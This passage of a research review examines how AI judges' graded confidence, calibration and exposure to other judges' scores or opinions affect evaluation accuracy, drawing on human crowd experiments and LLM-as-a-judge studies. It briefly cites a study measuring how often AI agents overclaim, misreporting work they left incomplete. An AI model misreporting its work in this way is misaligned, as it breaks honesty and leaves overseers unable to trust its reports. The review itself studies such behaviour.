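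The researchers put people in 13 decentralised networks of 40, where everyone had the same number of connections, and 13 centralised networks of the same size, where one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else. People in both kinds of network gave a private estimate, saw the average estimate of their connections, and then revised twice. People in eight control groups also answered three times but saw nobody else's estimates, so the effect of seeing them can be separated from the effect of answering again.

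Estimates in the decentralised networks became more alike, and their standard deviation fell by 43%. Average individual error fell by 23%. The error of the group's average, which matters more when combining estimates, fell by 10%. In the control groups, individual error fell by only 3% and the group's average did not improve significantly.

People with larger errors tended to revise their estimates more, with a correlation of 0.41 between error and revision. The correlation was still 0.25 when the researchers compared people who were equally far from the estimates they saw, so the pattern did not arise only because inaccurate people tend to be further from everyone else and have further to move. Groups in which error and revision were more strongly correlated also improved more.

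Becker connects the pattern with other findings that confident people are more accurate on average, but nobody in this experiment stated how confident they were, including the people who held firm. A numerical scale can help in this situation even if nobody uses it to express doubt, because it lets people move part of the way, while people giving verdicts can only stay or switch.

The benefit depended on whose estimates each person could see. The centralised networks did not reliably improve, because their results followed the person at the centre. The error of the group's average fell by 43% when that person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. The news experiment avoided this risk by showing everyone an average that weighted all members equally. A panel in which one AI judge answers first, or writes a summary for the others,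 would be closer to the centralised case.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 participants and found that a network's effect depends on how people's first estimates are distributed, as well as on the network's shape. A network that helps on one question may therefore do harm on another.

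### When exchange reduces diversity

Lorenz and colleagues (2011) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. Groups of 12 people estimated facts and then revised their estimates several times, with or without information about the others' answers. As Becker recounts, social information made the estimates less diverse without making the group's average significantly more accurate. People also became more confident as their estimates converged.

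The loss of diversity is less damaging than it may seem, for a reason that follows from a simple identity:

average individual error = error of the group's average + variance of the estimates

Error here is the squared distance from the truth, so if the variance falls while the group's average stays the same, individuals must have become more accurate. Farrell (2011) reanalyzed the same data and found that they had. Becker also argues that Lorenz and colleagues had too few groups to detect a realistic improvement in the average.

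Applying the identity to the three judges with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 shows why this helps an evaluator little. If the answer is correct, their average squared error is 0.243, while the squared error of their mean is 0.188. If all three move to the mean of 0.57, their average error falls to 0.188, but the evaluator could have obtained the same error by averaging their private probabilities. The average error falls by the same amount if the answer is wrong, so convergence makes the judges look better on average in either case.

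Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, looked for these two effects in six published datasets, including those of Lorenz and colleagues and of Becker, Brackbill and Centola. Across 2,236 trials, each consisting of one group answering one question, estimates became more alike 90% of the time. In decentralised groups that exchanged numbers and in groups that held unstructured discussions, people who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse, even when the group's average became less accurate. The exception was centralised networks whose average got worse, where Pilgrim and Becker found neither systematic benefit nor systematic harm to individuals.

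Pilgrim and Becker found that even the most accurate people in a group were more likely to improve than to get worse. They ranked people by their accuracy on other questions, to avoid mistaking a lucky first guess for skill. The ranking was coarse, though, so it might have missed a few real experts.

Pilgrim and Becker's mathematical analysis explains why the accuracy of the group's average is more fragile than that of individuals. The average improves when accurate people have more influence, and it can get worse when people with views close to the average do. If a group is biased, its most typical members share the bias, so giving them more influence strengthens it. Giving accurate people too much influence can also hurt, because even the most accurate individual may be less accurate than the group's average. Pilgrim and Becker couldn't measure these influences in the data, so their explanation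 depends on the model.

Their reanalysis covers experiments with numerical estimates and does not include the news study. It supports the claim that people usually benefit from seeing one another's numbers, but it doesn't test whether they would benefit less from seeing verdicts.

### Votes after exchange

Groups often have to turn their estimates into a decision. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, found that exchanging estimates can make a group's vote less accurate even when it makes the average estimate more accurate.

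The first experiment in *The Crowd Classification Problem* tested people who shared only their votes. In 60 trials, groups of 20 decided whether a quantity was above or below a threshold, such as whether more or less than 60% of Americans think science and technology improve our lives. They saw how the others had voted and then voted again. The table, based on the paper's counts, shows how the share of correct votes changed.

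| Majority before exchange | Share of correct votes rose | Unchanged | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (33 groups) | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong (26 groups) | 4 | 5 | 17 |
| Evenly split (1 group) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The exchange mostly enlarged each group's initial majority. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points in groups that started with a correct majority and fell by 6.3 in groups that started with a wrong one. More groups started right than wrong, so overall accuracy rose by about 2 points. But the counts imply that at most four of the 59 groups with a majority changed their verdict. In one group, a wrong majority grew from 53% to 74%, so treating the margin of the final vote as a sign of certainty would have been badly misleading.

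This happened even though only 13% of people who started with the right answer changed it, compared with 21% of those who started wrong. A difference like this can improve the group's average when people share numerical estimates, but it was not enough when they shared votes, because people in a minority see more disagreement than people in a majority and so have more reason to switch.

Sharing numbers before voting does not necessarily solve the problem. Becker and colleagues reanalysed three experiments in which people had exchanged estimates, and worked out how each person would have voted at a range of thresholds. They predicted that the initial majority would grow unless the threshold lay between the group's initial median and its final average. The prediction was correct in 76% to 84% of cases, depending on the dataset.

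In one trial, people estimated the calories in a meal that had 729. After they exchanged answers, their average estimate became more accurate, rising from 435 to 466. But a vote on whether the meal had fewer than 600 calories became less accurate, because the share of people who put it below 600 rose from 74% to 84%. The lowest estimates rose but stayed below 600, while some people who had been above 600 dropped below it.

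The rule also explains why the judges at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 all end up passing the answer if they keep moving towards their average. The pass mark of 0.5 lies between their median, 0.4, and their average, 0.57. If the first judge were at 0.6, the average would be 0.47 and the majority for failing the answer would grow. A minority, right or wrong, can win over a majority when it is far enough from the threshold to pull the average across.

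Becker and colleagues recommend that groups vote independently if they must vote, and otherwise exchange estimates and average them. This fits the news experiment, where the probability format had its clearest advantage when the researchers took the group's average and a much weaker one when they counted individual verdicts.

### Pairs who share their confidence

In the experiments described so far, people exchanged estimates or probabilities but did not discuss how much to trust each other. *Optimally Interacting Minds* (Bahrami and colleagues, 2010) studied pairs who could discuss this. Both people watched two brief displays, and each decided which one contained a slightly stronger pattern. When they disagreed, they talked and settled on a joint answer. Pairs whose members were similarly good at spotting the stronger pattern did better than their better member working alone. When one person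 was much less able, the pair did worse than the better member.

The researchers explained both results with a model in which each person communicates how sure they feel, measured as the strength of their evidence relative to their own level of noise, and the pair follows the stronger report. If the two people's sensitivities to the difference between the displays are s₁ and s₂, the pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂) / √2. Two people with a sensitivity of 1 reach 1.41 together. For sensitivities of 1 and 0.3, the result is 0.92, so the better person would do better alone. The pair does better than its stronger member only if the weaker one is more than about 41% as sensitive.

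A poor observer can feel as certain as a good one. If the pair could correct for this by giving more weight to the better observer's reports, their best possible sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²). This equals 1.04 in the second example and can never fall below the better member's sensitivity. Shared confidence therefore works best when it means the same thing for everyone, or when the group knows how to adjust it. Stinson and colleagues' gain from correcting each person's ratings separately is consistent with this.

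Bahrami's pairs talked freely, which could have helped them in ways other than sharing confidence. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, reproduced the benefit without any contact. He paired people who had worked alone and took the more confident person's answer. On tasks where most people were right, this method did better than the better member of the pair. So in such cases, pooling confidence can produce the gain without the two people influencing each other.

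On items where most people were wrong, the same method did worse than the better member. Koriat argues that confidence depends more on how widely people share an answer than on whether it is right. If a question has a tempting wrong answer, the people who choose it feel sure because the reasons for it come easily to mind. The few who get it right have to resist those reasons and feel less certain, so a group that follows its most confident members does worse. The condition in Zhu and colleagues' theorem fails on such questions, even if confident people are right on most others.

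Discussion could help on such questions if the minority can explain what the majority has missed, but experiments comparing discussion with an exchange of numbers have given mixed results. Becker describes a 1973 study by Gustafson and colleagues in which discussion improved estimates and written feedback did not. The groups in that study had answered several times, while the people working alone had answered once, so practice could account for some of the difference. Later experiments found benefits from exchanging written estimates. Becker also cites Navajas and colleagues (2018), who found that small groups that deliberated were more accurate than large numbers of people answering independently, but did not test groups that exchanged only numbers.

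Koriat's finding seems to conflict with the news experiment, where groups that started out wrong corrected themselves more often when they shared probabilities. If the most confident people had been wrong, seeing the average should have kept the group wrong. But many of the wrong averages may have been close to 50, so that a small shift by the more accurate members was enough to correct them. In that case, sharing probabilities would have helped mainly with stories people were unsure about, and the result would not extend to stories that most of the group confidently misjudged. The initial probabilities of the groups that corrected themselves would help to settle this, but Guilbeault and colleagues don't separate narrow errors from confident ones when they report these corrections.

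## Measurements of how well AI judges know when they are right

Koriat's experiments suggest that following the most confident people helps only on questions where confident people tend to be right. Researchers can check whether confident AI judges tend to be right by comparing each judge's confidence with its accuracy before the judges see one another's assessments. The result depends partly on how researchers measure confidence.

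### Three ways to get confidence from a judge

The simplest way to get a judge's confidence is to ask for it. The judge reads the output and gives its verdict with a number, such as "fail, 80". This takes one call to the model and a few extra words, and it works with any model that writes text. But sometimes the number is missing or unreadable. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked 13 judges for the probability that an answer was correct, and one judge failed to give a usable number 21% of the time. The researchers recorded such failures as 0.5, which makes them look the same as real doubt.

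Another way is to read the probabilities the model gives its possible verdicts. Before a model writes a word, it computes a score, or logit, for every word it could write next. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) raised e to the power of the logits for verdicts A and B, then divided each result by their sum. Logits of 2 and 0 become 7.39 and 1, so the judge's confidence in A is 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%. This needs no extra calls, but the company that runs the model must reveal the probabilities. According to Hsiao, OpenAI provided them for the 20 most likely words with GPT-4o, not at all with GPT-5, and for only five words with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, depending on the configuration.

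An evaluator also learns little from these probabilities if the judge explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, because the explanation has usually already determined the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tried to avoid this by making a judge answer with a single letter. But the main alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation and word fragments, and each of the other verdicts had a probability below one in 20 billion.

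The third way to get a confidence score is to repeat the judgment and count the answers. Tian and colleagues asked each judge the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and used the majority's share of the answers as the confidence. If seven answers were A and three were B, the verdict would be A with 70% confidence. This method works with any model, but it requires ten judgments instead of one.

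Repetition only measures how consistent a judge is with itself. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges were 86% consistent across repeated trials, but different judges agreed only 76% of the time. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first will do so in most of its ten trials, and the count will make that bias look like confidence. Some recent judges also rarely change their verdicts. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases eight times each, deciding whether an AI agent had been open about work it left incomplete. All eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases, so counting would have given 100% confidence in those cases.

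### Scoring ten judgments

Suppose a judge makes ten judgments. It states 90% confidence in five, and four of those are right. It states 80% confidence in the other five, and three of those are right. The last two columns of the table show the effect of rescaling the judge's stated confidence to match its accuracy.

| Judgments | Stated confidence | Result | Squared gap | Rescaled confidence | Squared gap after rescaling |
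|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.8 | right | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.8 | wrong | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| **Average of all ten** | 0.85 | 70% right | **0.225** | 0.70 | **0.200** |

The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 for the first five judgments and 0.2 for the other five, so the expected calibration error is 0.15. The Brier score is (1/N) Σ(cᵢ − zᵢ)², where cᵢ is the confidence in a judgment and zᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The judge scores 0.225, which is worse than the 0.21 it would get by stating 70% confidence every time.

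The Brier score has three parts, which *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports separately:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence, which is 0.025 here. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy, which is 0.01. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and equals 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This judge's confidence contains some information, but its overconfidence adds more error than that information removes.

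Rescaling removes the overconfidence, reducing the calibration error to zero and the Brier score to 0.20. However, the five judgments that had lower confidence before rescaling still do, so the AUROC stays at 0.62. Afrin and Shihab prove that this holds for any rescaling that preserves the order of the confidence scores, because the AUROC depends only on that order. Rescaling therefore can't help an evaluator choose which of a single judge's verdicts to double-check.

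Recalibrating a judge can change a panel's result, though. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides a judge's log-odds by a constant. If the judge at 0.9 in the earlier panel is so overconfident that the right constant is 3, its 0.9 becomes 0.68. The average with the two judges at 0.4 then falls from 0.57 to 0.49, and the answer fails.

Afrin and Shihab tested temperature scaling on eight small judges and eight kinds of task, from mathematics to summaries. With only 16 labelled answers from each task, scaling cut the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243 and left the AUROC at 0.611. Stating 50% every time would score 0.25, so the judges' confidence was much worse than that baseline before scaling and only slightly better afterwards.

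Corrections that work on one task may fail on another. Platt scaling, which can also shift all of a judge's log-odds up or down, made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases when fitted on a different task, compared with 12% when fitted on 16 answers from the same task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier judge tested, started with a better Brier score of 0.232. Corrections from other tasks made that score worse by 0.052 on average, while corrections from the same task improved it by the same amount.

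### Overconfidence and round numbers

Tian and colleagues measured 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one is correct and the other subtly wrong. When they asked GPT-4o to state its confidence, it was right half the time, with a calibration error of 39 percentage points. The error was higher when they estimated its confidence from verdict probabilities (45 points) or from ten repeated judgments (47 points). The two most accurate judges, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, were right 77% of the time, with calibration errors of about 12 points. Some of the weakest results are hard to interpret. For example, Mistral-Nemo was right only 20% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance, perhaps because ties or unusable replies counted as wrong.

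Overconfidence is harder to detect on easy tests. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found in *Calibrating LLM Judges* that a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had a calibration error of 0.145 on JudgeBench but only 0.045 on RewardBench, where judges are right more often.

Radharapu and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts from the judge's internal activity whether its verdict is right. On JudgeBench, the probe's calibration error was 0.077, about half that of the same judge's stated confidence. On RewardBench, its error was 0.067, worse than that of stated confidence, because the probe's confidence estimates were too low. A probe takes about a tenth as much computation to run as judging repeatedly, but it requires labelled judgments for training and access to the model's internals, which companies don't provide for closed models.

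Newer judges are not necessarily better calibrated. Hsiao compared ten models at deciding whether texts were faithful to their sources. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4 had a calibration error of 12.7 points, compared with 8.0 for the older GPT-4o. Hsiao then warned the judges that they had been overconfident in the past, and added the self-debate described earlier. GPT-5.4's error fell from 12.7 to 9.1 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 9.1 to 3.3. The warning accounted for nearly all of the improvement in calibration. Together, the two changes lowered balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful texts) by 1.8 points among older models and raised it by 0.7 among newer ones.

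The judges also used more of the 0–100 scale after these changes, which Hsiao counts as an improvement. But using more of the scale doesn't mean the scores are more informative, since a judge that picked numbers at random would also use most of it.

Models tend to report their confidence using the same few round numbers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models to answer questions and state their confidence, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100% confidence on 68% of questions, but was right on only 79% of those. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers somewhat better than the usual 0 to 100. Words may work better than either scale. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), one model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it had to give a number, and in 14%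 when it could use words.

Confidence ratings can be informative even when most are near the top of the scale. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) found that the typical model, when answering questions, stated at least 90% confidence on over nine-tenths of them, but that a cutoff between 90% and 95% separated right from wrong answers for most models. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), an AI judge decided which of two stories was more like a third and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It chose 5 for most items and agreed with people on 93% of those. When it chose 2 or 3, its agreement was close to chance.

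Still, bunching means that averaging a panel's confidence will rarely change the result of a vote. Even a judge that is certain of a fail can overturn two passes only if the passes average below 75% confidence. Log-odds pooling can use smaller differences near the top. A fail at 99% has odds of 99, which outweighs two passes at 90%, whose combined odds are 9 × 9 = 81. But then the result depends on whether a judge is right more often at 99% than at 90%, which is doubtful for a model that is right 79% of the time when it claims to be certain.

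### What a judge's most likely score leaves out

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) showed in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that evaluators can gain accuracy from a single judge's quality scores by using the probabilities of all the scores it could give. Evaluators usually keep only the most likely score. Suppose a judge scoring answers from 1 to 9 gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The answers tie at 7 if evaluators use the most likely score, but the first wins by 7.4 to 6.6 if they use the mean.

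The mean of a judge's score distribution was more accurate than its most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers separately and without explaining its reasoning, using the mean raised accuracy from 84% to 88%. Nearly all of that gain came from breaking ties. The most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, which earned half credit, and the better answer had the higher mean in 72% of those pairs. Breaking ties therefore added 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 percentage points.

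Graded judgments also helped when Wang and colleagues showed a judge the same two answers in both orders. If the judge prefers answer A with a probability of 0.9 in one order and answer B with 0.6 in the other, the two verdicts cancel out, but A still has the higher average probability, 0.65 to 0.35. For Llama-3.1-8B, combining the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised accuracy on RewardBench from 57% to 73%. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model with a strong order bias, so more consistent judges would probably gain less.

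Reasoning before judging removed some of this advantage. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation before scoring an answer on RewardBench, the spread of its possible scores shrank by more than half. Using the mean score, judges were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. However, smaller judges often needed to reason first when choosing directly between two answers.

It is less clear whether reasoning improves calibration. In Hsiao's experiment, adding free-form reasoning to the warning slightly narrowed the spread of stated confidence but barely changed calibration. For models answering questions, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that more reasoning effort generally improved calibration, while Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that it worsened calibration on questions about climate and health. Feng,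 Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that more reasoning made judges only slightly more consistent. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

### Leaving doubtful cases to people

An evaluator can also use confidence to decide which verdicts to accept. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets the evaluator choose how often accepted verdicts should match the majority of human annotators, such as 90% of the time. The method starts with a very strict confidence cutoff, tests it on a sample of human-labelled cases, and lowers it for as long as a statistical upper bound on the disagreement rate stays below the chosen limit, which is 10% in this example. A cheap judge evaluates each case first, and cases below its cutoff go to stronger judges. If the strongest judge's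 confidence is also below its cutoff, the case gets no verdict, and the evaluator can ask a person.

Sharing graded confidence helps only if the judge tends to be more confident in its right verdicts than in its wrong ones. When GPT-4-turbo compared chatbot answers, its stated confidence and its verdict probabilities both had calibration errors of about 0.22. But stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55, while verdict probabilities reached 0.64. Jung and colleagues showed the judge sample preferences from five human annotators, one annotator at a time, and averaged the five sets of probabilities. This lowered the calibration error to 0.095 and raised the AUROC to 0.72.

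They then tested the full method on summaries, with a target of 90% agreement. It gave verdicts on 56% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. For comparison, they accepted every verdict for which GPT-4-turbo's confidence was at least 90%. That covered 90% of cases but met the target in only 42% of the splits. The full method left nearly half of the cases without a verdict, which could be expensive if people have to judge them all.

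### When judges accept almost everything

Judges can also be consistently biased in one direction. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. People checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

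Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. A judge that accepted everything would have been right more than 92% of the time, so a judge can have high overall accuracy despite a bias toward accepting feedback.

A majority vote did not help, catching only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid items.

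The veto was better at estimating how much of a model's feedback was valid than at judging individual items. Its largest estimation error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote after the researchers repaired missing data. But in a batch of 1,000 items, 75 of them invalid, its catch and acceptance rates imply that it would reject 23 invalid items and 42 valid ones. Its estimate would still be 93.5% valid, close to the true 92.5%, because the 52 invalid items it accepted would roughly offset the 42 valid ones it rejected.

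A veto makes sense here because a fail from a lenient judge is much more informative than a pass. If a judge accepts 96% of valid items and catches 25% of invalid ones, a fail is 6.25 times as likely for an invalid item as for a valid one (0.25 / 0.04), while a pass is 1.28 times as likely for a valid item as for an invalid one (0.96 / 0.75). If judges erred independently, one fail would outweigh seven passes.

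Even so, an item that this judge fails has a 66% chance of being valid, because so few items are invalid. A pass raises the chance to 94%. If the judge reported these probabilities, an evaluator with a cutoff of 50% would accept every item. With a cutoff of 80%, the evaluator could send the failed items to a person, who would find about a third of them invalid.

Stated confidence could improve on verdicts alone if judges are less sure when they wrongly accept an item. Suppose every judge gives valid items a probability of 0.95 and invalid ones 0.7. They would pass everything, so neither a vote nor a veto could find the invalid items, but a cutoff of 0.8 would catch them all. Averaging the probabilities wouldn't help unless the evaluator also moved the cutoff, and they would need labelled examples to set it. Jain and colleagues collected only verdicts, so their study can't show whether judges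 were less confident when they wrongly accepted an item. If lenient judges are as uniformly confident as the relevance judges described earlier, even a better cutoff would catch few invalid items.

Labelled examples can also correct a judge's overall pass rate. Jain and colleagues used human labels for five models' feedback to estimate how often each judge accepts valid items and catches invalid ones, and reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a similar correction for a single judge. In its basic form, with a as the share of valid items accepted and b as the share of invalid items caught:

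true share valid = (pass rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

For the lenient judge, the divisor is 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.21, so a one-point error in the pass rate becomes an error of nearly five points in the result. The correction also does not identify which items are invalid.

Showing AI judges the reasoning behind an answer may make them more lenient. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), the judge Qwen3-8B passed 57% of the wrong answers in one dataset when it saw only the answers, and 91% when it also saw the reasoning.

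An evaluator can therefore gain quite a lot from graded confidence before the judges share anything with each other, but mainly by breaking ties and choosing cases for people to check. If the evaluator has human labels from the same kind of task, correcting each judge's scale and choosing a good cutoff can help further. A fair test of whether sharing confidence between judges improves accuracy would use a panel with these advantages as its baseline.

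## Experiments that show an AI judge someone else's score or opinion

Researchers can study one step of an exchange between judges separately by showing a judge someone else's assessment and then asking for its own. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) did this with randomly chosen scores in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for the pull of an irrelevant number on people's estimates. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the UN. The estimates were 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% when it had stopped at 65.

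### A random earlier score

Kapetanovic and colleagues used 20 texts, five each for summarising, reviewing code, creative writing and answering factual questions. Eight judges rated each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptable. In the baseline version, the judge saw the task, the text and the scoring guide. A second version also described the text as a revision. A third added an attempt number and a "prior score", a random number from 0 to just under 4. The researchers attempted 192,000 evaluations and got 185,271 usable scores.

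The table compares the version that included a prior score with the baseline.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

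The fall in scores was statistically significant for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, but neither increase in acceptance was significant. A small shift in scores can change many verdicts when many texts are close to the pass mark. Gemma-2-9B lowered its scores by only 0.07, but its acceptance rate fell by almost 6 percentage points.

The effect also varied by kind of task. Scores fell by about 0.05 on average for code reviews, compared with about 0.3 for the other three kinds. The thousands of repeated calls give a precise average for these 20 texts, but 20 texts are a small sample of what judges grade.

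All the prior scores were low because the experiment imitated a system in which accepted texts aren't reviewed again. It therefore can't show whether a high score would raise ratings. The prompt with the score also contained an attempt number and had a different layout, so the score alone may not explain the full effect. A version with an irrelevant number in the same place would help separate these causes.

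### Does the value of the score matter?

If a judge reacts the same way to every low score, sharing exact scores is no more useful than sharing a fail. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked this by reading the probabilities that GPT-4.1 gave to the first digit of its score for one piece of creative writing. Without a prior score, it gave the digit 5 a probability of 93% and the digit 4 a probability of 7%. With a prior score of 1, 2, 3 or 3.9, the probability of a 4 was almost 100% every time, so the value of the low score made practically no difference.

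Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker form of this pattern on a single text, and two larger Llama models barely reacted. The first digit also omits any variation in the decimals. GPT-4.1's average score when shown a prior score was 4.36, so it gave decimals too, and these could have varied with the value it saw.

On another text, a summary, GPT-4.1's score clearly changed with the value of the prior score, rising by about 0.27 for each extra point. GPT-4.1 gave the summary an average of 4.25 without a prior score and 3.82 with one, and the prior scores averaged 2.48. The 3.82 is close to a weighted average that gives the prior score a quarter of the weight (0.75 × 4.25 + 0.25 × 2.48 = 3.81). The value therefore affected GPT-4.1's score for one text but not the other, and two texts are too few to show which is typical.

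The researchers tried two remedies on the same summary. When GPT-4.1 assessed each criterion step by step, the total effect grew from −0.43 to −0.63, because reasoning raised the score it gave without a prior score, while the score with one stayed at about 3.8. A warning to disregard earlier scores left the total effect at −0.46. With the warning, GPT-4.1's rating no longer depended on the value of the prior score, but it was still lower whenever it saw one.

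### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages from a company's compliance system. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had got about half of them right.

The classifier had mislabelled 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of them when it judged them without the classifier's label, but 25 when it saw the wrong label, which is 48% fewer. The researchers also showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label for the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167 (10.18%).

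The warning worked better here than on the summary. On the 219 messages, GPT-4.1 was right 74.4% of the time with or without the wrong labels. On the messages the classifier got wrong, the labels still reduced the correction rate from 29.7% to 22.5%.

Every label in this test was wrong, so the test could only measure harm. In normal use, about half of the classifier's labels would be right. If its errors were evenly spread over the other two labels, each label would be twice as likely to appear when it was true as when either alternative was true (0.5 / 0.25). A judge that took this into account would sometimes follow a wrong label but would be more accurate overall. To show whether GPT-4.1 gave the labels too much weight, the test would also need to include correct ones.

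### The same answer with and without other opinions

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) showed judges other people's answers to the question rather than scores for the answer they were rating. Four small open models first answered questions in one to three sentences. They then answered again after reading views that the researchers had written and attributed to six named people. The six views were all correct, all the same wrong answer, or evenly split.

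Judges rated each revised answer twice on a scale of 1 to 5. They saw only the question and the answer for the blind rating, and also saw the six opinions for the informed rating. The answer was identical both times, so a consistent difference between the ratings had to come from seeing the opinions.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the six opinions were correct and lower ratings when they were wrong. Seeing six correct opinions multiplied its odds of giving a higher rating by about 1.9. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed. The average rating from a panel of judges like Mistral and Gemma could therefore look stable even when both are reacting to the opinions.

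It is hard to tell which reaction is better because the analysis doesn't account for whether the answer agreed with the opinions. A judge that gives a lower rating when shown six wrong opinions may have correctly penalised an answer that copied their mistake, or it may have penalised a correct answer for disagreeing with them.

The four open judges separated correct from wrong answers less well when they rated blind than when the prompt included the correct answer. Across three benchmarks, their blind ratings averaged 3.91 for known correct answers and 2.32 for known wrong ones, compared with 4.90 and 1.60 when they had the correct answer. Guerra and colleagues suggest that judges could rate an answer blind and then report whether the interaction changes their rating. An evaluator could then compare the private rating with the revised one.

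The opinions also changed the answers themselves. Guerra and colleagues used a separate classifier to estimate false endorsement, the probability that an answer supports a particular wrong claim. On TruthfulQA, it averaged 14.2% when the models simply answered again, 9.0% after six correct opinions and 32.6% after six wrong ones. They conclude that wrong peers mislead models much more than correct peers help them.

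That conclusion depends partly on the measure. False endorsement could fall by at most 14.2 points but rise by 85.8. The estimated overall truthfulness of the answers changed almost symmetrically, rising from 80% to 91% after correct opinions and falling to 71% after wrong ones. The case for an asymmetry is stronger on the other two benchmarks, where wrong opinions more than doubled false endorsement and correct ones reduced it by less than one point.

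### How much weight another opinion deserves

If two judges rate a text on the same scale with equal accuracy and independent errors, the best estimate is the midpoint between their scores, so each score deserves half the weight. GPT-4.1 gave the prior score about a quarter of the weight when it rated the summary. That would have been too little for a score from an equally accurate judge, but it was too much for a random number, which deserves no weight. The prompt presented the score as a genuine earlier evaluation, so it was reasonable for GPT-4.1 to move somewhat toward it. An earlier score would deserve less weight if the text had been revised since.

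For a two-way question, Bayes' rule gives the right amount. If a judge has confidence c in its verdict and a source with accuracy r disagrees, the odds that the judge is right become:

c / (1 − c) × (1 − r) / r

If a judge is 80% confident and a source that is right 70% of the time disagrees with it, the judge should lower its confidence to about 63% (odds of 4 × 3/7) but keep its verdict. A judge should switch only if the source's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. This again assumes that the judge and the source make independent errors.

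*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared models with this rule. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then read which one another model had chosen and that model's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers made up the other model, so they could set its answer and accuracy.

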